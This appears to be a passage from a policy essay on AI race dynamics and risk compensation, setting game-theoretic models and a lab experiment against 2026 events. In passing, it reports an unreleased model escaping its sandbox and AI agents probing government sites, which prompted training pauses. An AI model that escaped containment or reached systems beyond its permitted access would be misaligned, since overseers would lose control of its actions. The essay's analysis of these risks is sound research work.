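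A week later *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published an unusually stark warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people never intended and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warned that armies are deploying autonomous weapons faster and leaving commanders less time to decide, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict, and accused "certain countries" of destroying trust with repeated export controls.

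Trump and Xi met at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned against strict AI regulation, days after his government had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through other countries (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)). Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Trump said the two had agreed on "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

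Neither side has shown that it will give anything up. jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's published record of the meeting contains little more detail. The China specialist Matt Sheehan considers the *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion, and it doesn't call for slower development. Its complaint about export controls also serves China's interests.

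Within a few weeks, both governments expressed more concern about AI, while the United States tightened its chip controls and set deadlines for its drone command. More capable AI may explain both the concern and the American measures, since a system that could threaten humanity is also one a government would fear a rival having. A leader's alarm is therefore poor evidence that a country is about to slow its AI development. But it may make an agreement easier, because two governments that fear the same accident have something to negotiate about.

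Qing Yuan suggests starting with uses that neither side finds sensitive, including public health monitoring, climate warnings and disaster relief. These are typical choices for selective acceleration, and here they might reduce rivalry. If Chinese and American scientists ran a disease-warning system together, each government could see what the other's software did. In the earlier example, analysts who lowered their estimate of the chance of a threat from 20% to 5% would no longer have a reason to speed up.

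They would be wrong to revise it that far because of one health project. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union supplied much of the vaccine for the worldwide eradication of smallpox while secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. With a shared system for disease warnings, each government would see how the other tracks outbreaks, but it would need inspectors in the other country's data centres to learn what developers there were training.

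## Whether better defences lower the stakes of a race or invite more risk

Governments hurry to build better AI partly because they fear what a rival could do with it. Defences make a rival's lead less frightening, which weakens the motive to race. A country whose power grid can withstand AI-assisted attacks, for example, loses less by being a year behind. But defences also make accidents less harmful, so there is less reason to be careful. This may lead to more risk-taking, known as risk compensation, which can cancel some or all of the protection.

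If a defence lowers the stakes of the race, it reduces t in the comparison B − vt and could even make t negative, which counts in the defence's favour. Economists and political scientists have studied both this effect and the risk-taking that defences may invite, mainly with mathematical models. The models can't measure how strong the effects are in real life, but they help identify what each depends on.

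### When losing costs less

Take an invented contest between two equally matched countries. Each chooses how much effort to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If G is the gap in value between winning and losing, a country that spends x while its rival spends y expects to gain, compared with losing for certain,

Gx/(x + y) − x

One more point of effort raises a country's expected prize by Gy/(x + y)². Each country adds effort until that increase only just offsets the extra point. Because the countries are alike, they both stop when each one's effort equals a quarter of the gap.

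If winning is worth 100 points and losing is worth nothing, each country spends 25. If defences let the loser keep 40 points, the gap between winning and losing shrinks to 60 and each spends 15. Both countries save effort, and each still has an even chance of winning.

Other defences would leave the gap unchanged or widen it, as these invented values illustrate.

| Defence | Value of winning | Value of losing | Effort by each country |
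|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Air filters that help both countries equally | 110 | 10 | 25 |
| Secure software that limits what the winner can do to the loser | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| A protective tool that only the leader's newest model can run | 120 | 0 | 30 |

Air filters save lives but don't make losing the race less frightening. A tool that depends on the newest model makes leading more attractive, so it could intensify the race even if nobody paid a developer for it. Secure software narrows the gap between winning and losing, but only a little if the winner could still attack in some other way, which is why Barnett and Scher want defences in every domain.

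If effort means compute, cutting it from 25 to 15 would cause a delay of more than four months, based on the formula used earlier for lost compute. A protective programme that narrowed the gap by 0.1% would delay frontier development by about six hours, nearly cancelling the seven hours by which $100 million a year in fees brings it forward.

However, private companies do most frontier development, and they compete to win customers as well as to protect national security. A safer power grid does little to help a company that falls behind in that market. Better defences should therefore reduce rivalry between states more than competition between companies.

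Another model supports the idea that lower stakes make a race safer. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states competing to use a dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. Defences that stop a small lead from being decisive should therefore reduce the danger.

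### When accidents cost less

The opposite effect appears in an invented model of one AI developer. It chooses a speed c and receives

c − (k/2)hc²

Here h is the hazard, or how dangerous development is at a given speed, and k is how heavily the developer weighs accidents. An extra unit of speed earns the developer one point and adds khc to the losses from accidents, so the developer chooses the speed c = 1/(kh). Halving h therefore doubles the developer's speed. The total risk, hc², also doubles, because c² quadruples while h halves.

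The result reverses if a shortage of compute already keeps the developer slower than it would choose to be. The developer then can't speed up when the hazard halves, so total risk halves too. If it can speed up a little, total risk still falls as long as speed rises by less than about 41%, and stays the same if speed rises by that amount.

People who believe that developers already go as fast as they can should therefore expect little risk compensation. If that belief is right, better hospital software is unlikely to lead developers to go much faster.

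Compensation also requires the developer to care about the harm the defence prevents. If a developer would never pay for a hospital's losses, protecting the hospital doesn't change the developer's k or h. Buterin's liability rules would make the developer pay, so it would be more careful, but it would also have more reason to speed up once hospitals were well protected.

### Trammell's model of one AI company

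Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, explores the same problem with a model in which outsiders do safety work first and one AI company then responds. S is the amount of safety work, and C is how capable the company makes its AI or how widely it deploys it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The company values a catastrophe at zero and survival at C + L, where L is the value it puts on life without the AI. It maximises

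e^(−C/S) × (C + L)

The best choice is C = S − L, or no AI if S is no larger than L. When the company deploys AI, the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − L/S)).

If the company considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, L is zero and the chance of survival is always about 37%. More safety work then leads to more capable AI but doesn't change the risk. If L is positive, which Trammell thinks is more typical, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. It raises the chance only if the company considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

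These results assume that the company can always gain more by increasing C. In practice, there is a limit to what it can build or sell. The table sets L at 1 and compares a company that faces no limit with one that can't raise C above 1.

| Safety work (S) | C without a limit | Survival without a limit | Survival with a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
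| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

With a limit, safety work at first makes a catastrophe more likely, because it leads the company to deploy something it otherwise wouldn't. Once the company reaches the limit, more safety work makes survival more likely. Trammell sees the same pattern in aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Once flying became common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because pilots had little to gain from recklessness.

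Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether people take more risks when they are better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no such effect. Evidence for the effect is especially strong in NASCAR motor racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race. Trammell expects extra risk-taking to offset only part of the safety gain in most fields, and doesn't claim to know how large the effect is in AI.

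Compensation also takes time. Drivers have to notice that their cars are safer, and an AI company has to build the more capable system that better safeguards allow. Until then, people benefit fully from the protection. Compensation is therefore less of a worry for someone who mainly wants hospitals to survive the next three years than for someone planning for the next thirty.

Trammell recommends improving the safety of systems that companies were going to deploy anyway, without making more dangerous systems safer to deploy by the same amount. A tool that installs patches in hospitals fits this advice fairly well, because it protects against attackers who already have capable AI but does little to make the next model safe to train. Defences that look better than they are pose a greater danger, since people may take more risks based on the protection they think they have.

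### Whether developers are holding back

A commenter on Trammell's notes argued that compensation can happen only if companies already show "meaningful restraint", holding back a lot because of safety. The commenter saw little such restraint in 2024 and thought there might never be much. Trammell largely agreed that there was little at the time but thought this could well change as AI became more dangerous.

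Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying AI competition, makes a similar point with a web version of the safety-performance trade-off model, which Robert Trager and four colleagues designed. Companies in the model can accept more risk in return for more capable AI, which helps them beat their competitors. A safety breakthrough that every company learns about makes each level of capability safer, but it also encourages companies to choose a higher level, and competition can push them far enough to cancel the whole safety gain.

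The gain in safety remains if companies have reached a "performance boundary", where making AI more capable would cost too much. Small safety improvements therefore reduce risk most reliably when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. More cautious companies still have room to speed up. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that an improvement would raise the total risk, since in this model that requires two restrictive assumptions. But the model doesn't account for the possibility that safety research moves the boundary, as critics say RLHF did.

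OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the best evidence that developers now hold back at least sometimes. In August it reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. The company used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covered.

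OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in three months. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

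Safety may not have been the only reason for caution. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that OpenAI was also short of compute and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. But the research delays were a serious setback, and a company that cared only about speed would probably have avoided them.

These decisions reassure people who thought developers would never slow down, but they also make risk compensation more plausible. A company that slows down in response to danger, as OpenAI did, may also speed up when the danger falls. Anthropic may be an example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If that's true, better safeguards let Anthropic keep going while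 a competitor stopped. Total risk could still be lower, because a safer company can go faster and still cause fewer accidents.

The safeguards in these cases are inside the companies. Nobody has shown that better defences elsewhere, such as patched software in hospitals, would have shortened OpenAI's pauses. They might have that effect indirectly, since an escaped model that failed to break into anything would cause less alarm and give developers a weaker warning.

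### When both effects work at once

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait to learn more, use a weaker version that it understands better, or use the most powerful version it has. If a disaster happens, each state loses one point. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the "enmity" between them.

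Making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, and neither uses it if the risk is above about 20%. Cutting the risk per attempt from just over 20% to just under 17% therefore raises the overall chance of disaster, because both states start using that version. Further safety improvements lower the overall chance, because the states already always use it and can't respond by taking more risk.

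Lower enmity never raises the overall risk in the model, which supports defences that make losing less terrible. But it also makes rivals more cautious, which leaves them more room to take extra risks when the technology becomes safer. After a defence has lowered the stakes, a small improvement in the technology's safety is therefore more likely to backfire, and it may take a large one to do any good.

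Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a related result for two companies that keep advancing until they choose to stop. The danger grows as they advance, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. In one example, the furthest they go before stopping is

(1/κ) ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀]

Here λ₀ is the initial hazard, κ is how fast it grows, β is the value of better technology in itself, and γ is how strongly a lead increases a company's market share. Weaker rivalry means a lower γ, so companies stop sooner, while a lower λ₀ lets them go further.

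The example's formula also gives the total hazard up to that point, which is (β + γ/2 − λ₀)/κ. The table starts with values from the paper's charts (β = 0.3, κ = 0.4, γ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.2) and then changes γ and λ₀ for illustration.

| Change | Furthest point reached | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 78% |
| Half the starting hazard | 5.2 | 83% |
| Half the rivalry | 2.5 | 58% |
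| Both | 4.3 | 68% |

Halving the hazard raises the chance of disaster to 83% because the companies go further. If they had still stopped at 3.5, the chance would have fallen to 53%. When rivalry is also halved, the chance is lower than at the start, even though the companies build more advanced technology. A defence that reduces both the danger and the advantage of leading could therefore be worthwhile even if companies respond by taking somewhat more risk.

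The example assumes that each company immediately sees when the other stops. If there is a long delay, both may race forever, because a company that stops can't count on its competitor to follow in time. Tools that check whether others are keeping an agreement, which Forethought wants to speed up, could help. But they may do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because a company that expects to find out sooner may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

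*Racing to Ruin* and *Safety Not Guaranteed* both treat danger as a reason to hold back. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner gains so much that companies deploy AI as fast as possible even when they expect to lose by it on balance. A worse potential catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which this happens. Less severe catastrophes would narrow that range but wouldn't necessarily slow the race, since some companies would then deploy AI because it had become profitable.

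### More competitors, more money

Fees from beneficial uses also give developers more to spend on both speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between the two. In this model, splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that a company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by somebody else, so it may as well try to win.

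In this model, giving each company more money always brings AGI sooner. With few competitors, it may also make AGI safer because companies can afford both speed and safety, but in a crowded industry it raises the risk. So even if hospital fees speed up frontier development, they needn't make it more dangerous. If they don't, v would be smaller in the B − vt comparison. A company that credibly commits to caution can also lead its competitors to slow down.

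Polborn's earlier model, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), gives the opposite result about the number of companies, with additional competitors making all of them less reckless. In that model, everyone dies if any competitor crosses an unknown threshold, and the most reckless competitor determines how far all of them go. The disagreement shows how much such conclusions depend on a model's assumptions, and policy should not rest on either model alone.

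Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask which companies' compute a government should subsidise. A large enough subsidy to one company can make a disaster very unlikely, because competitors can no longer keep up and the subsidised company has room to be careful. But subsidising a company that is only slightly more careful than its competitors often makes a disaster more likely. A health ministry that buys from the developer it considers safest therefore shouldn't assume that its purchases make the race safer.

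Gan tries to separate two causes of racing, competition for commercial leadership and the fact that each developer bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's model, a common limit on research would lengthen a race among three developers from 18 months to 69. Removing the commercial competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between these two cases. That share falls to 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removing the causes, and to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

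The contest therefore matters a great deal in Gan's model, but it is a commercial contest, which cyber defences barely affect. Safety measures that don't change the contest reduce risk much less than a common limit does. If every developer spent 25% of its compute on safety, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, whereas the common limit would reduce it to 4%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so each developer in the model still gains as much from going faster.

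### A race in the laboratory

Models assume that people weigh risks and prizes consistently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who got further won 100 units of play money.

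A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of this depended on how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

The size of the prize may explain part of this. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the other player always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 units. Choosing Unsafe once wins the whole prize, with expected earnings of about 103 units if the maximum risk is 60% and 99 if it is 90%, so the higher maximum risk hardly reduces the incentive to get slightly ahead.

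When the researchers explored the data afterwards, they also found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. That result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that a larger lead made Unsafe slightly more likely.

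The most useful finding for selective acceleration may be that, contrary to the prediction, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% didn't make people more careful. Lowering it from 90% to 60% therefore probably wouldn't have made them more reckless. This counts somewhat against risk compensation, though a much larger drop in risk might have changed behaviour. The link between players' choices and their opponent's last move suggests that restraint and recklessness can both spread, but the experiment can't prove that one move caused the next.

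A short game for small sums also can't show what company directors would do with billions of dollars at stake. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a real AI disaster could hurt everyone. The researchers kept the competition the same in every group, so they didn't test whether lower stakes would slow the race.

A follow-up experiment could test both effects by randomly varying whether the loser gets nothing or 40 units, and whether a setback takes all of a player's earnings or half. If the payment to the loser reduced Unsafe choices more than the smaller setback losses increased them, defences that softened both losing and setbacks would make this kind of race safer.

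### When defenders hurry too

Defenders can also take too much risk trying to keep up with AI. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the Associated Press (2026) reported no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages or that they were connected. But organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can break the systems they are meant to protect. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage.

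That is official evidence about one outage, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own outage. Still, it shows why installing patches sooner isn't always better. Suppose a hospital can test a patch for two weeks or install it immediately, with a 0.5% chance that the untested patch causes an outage as harmful as an attack. If the unpatched flaw carries a 5% yearly chance of an attack, the chance of one during the two-week wait is only about 0.2%, so the hospital should test the patch first. If better AI raises the yearly chance to 30%, the chance during the wait rises to about 1.2%, and the hospital should install the patch immediately.

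The hospital is right to hurry in the second case, but it is still worse off because it must accept a 0.5% chance of an outage that testing could have prevented. Faster frontier development can therefore make even a good defence less valuable by leaving defenders too little time to use it carefully. A tool that tested patches in an hour would let the hospital test the patch without a long delay.
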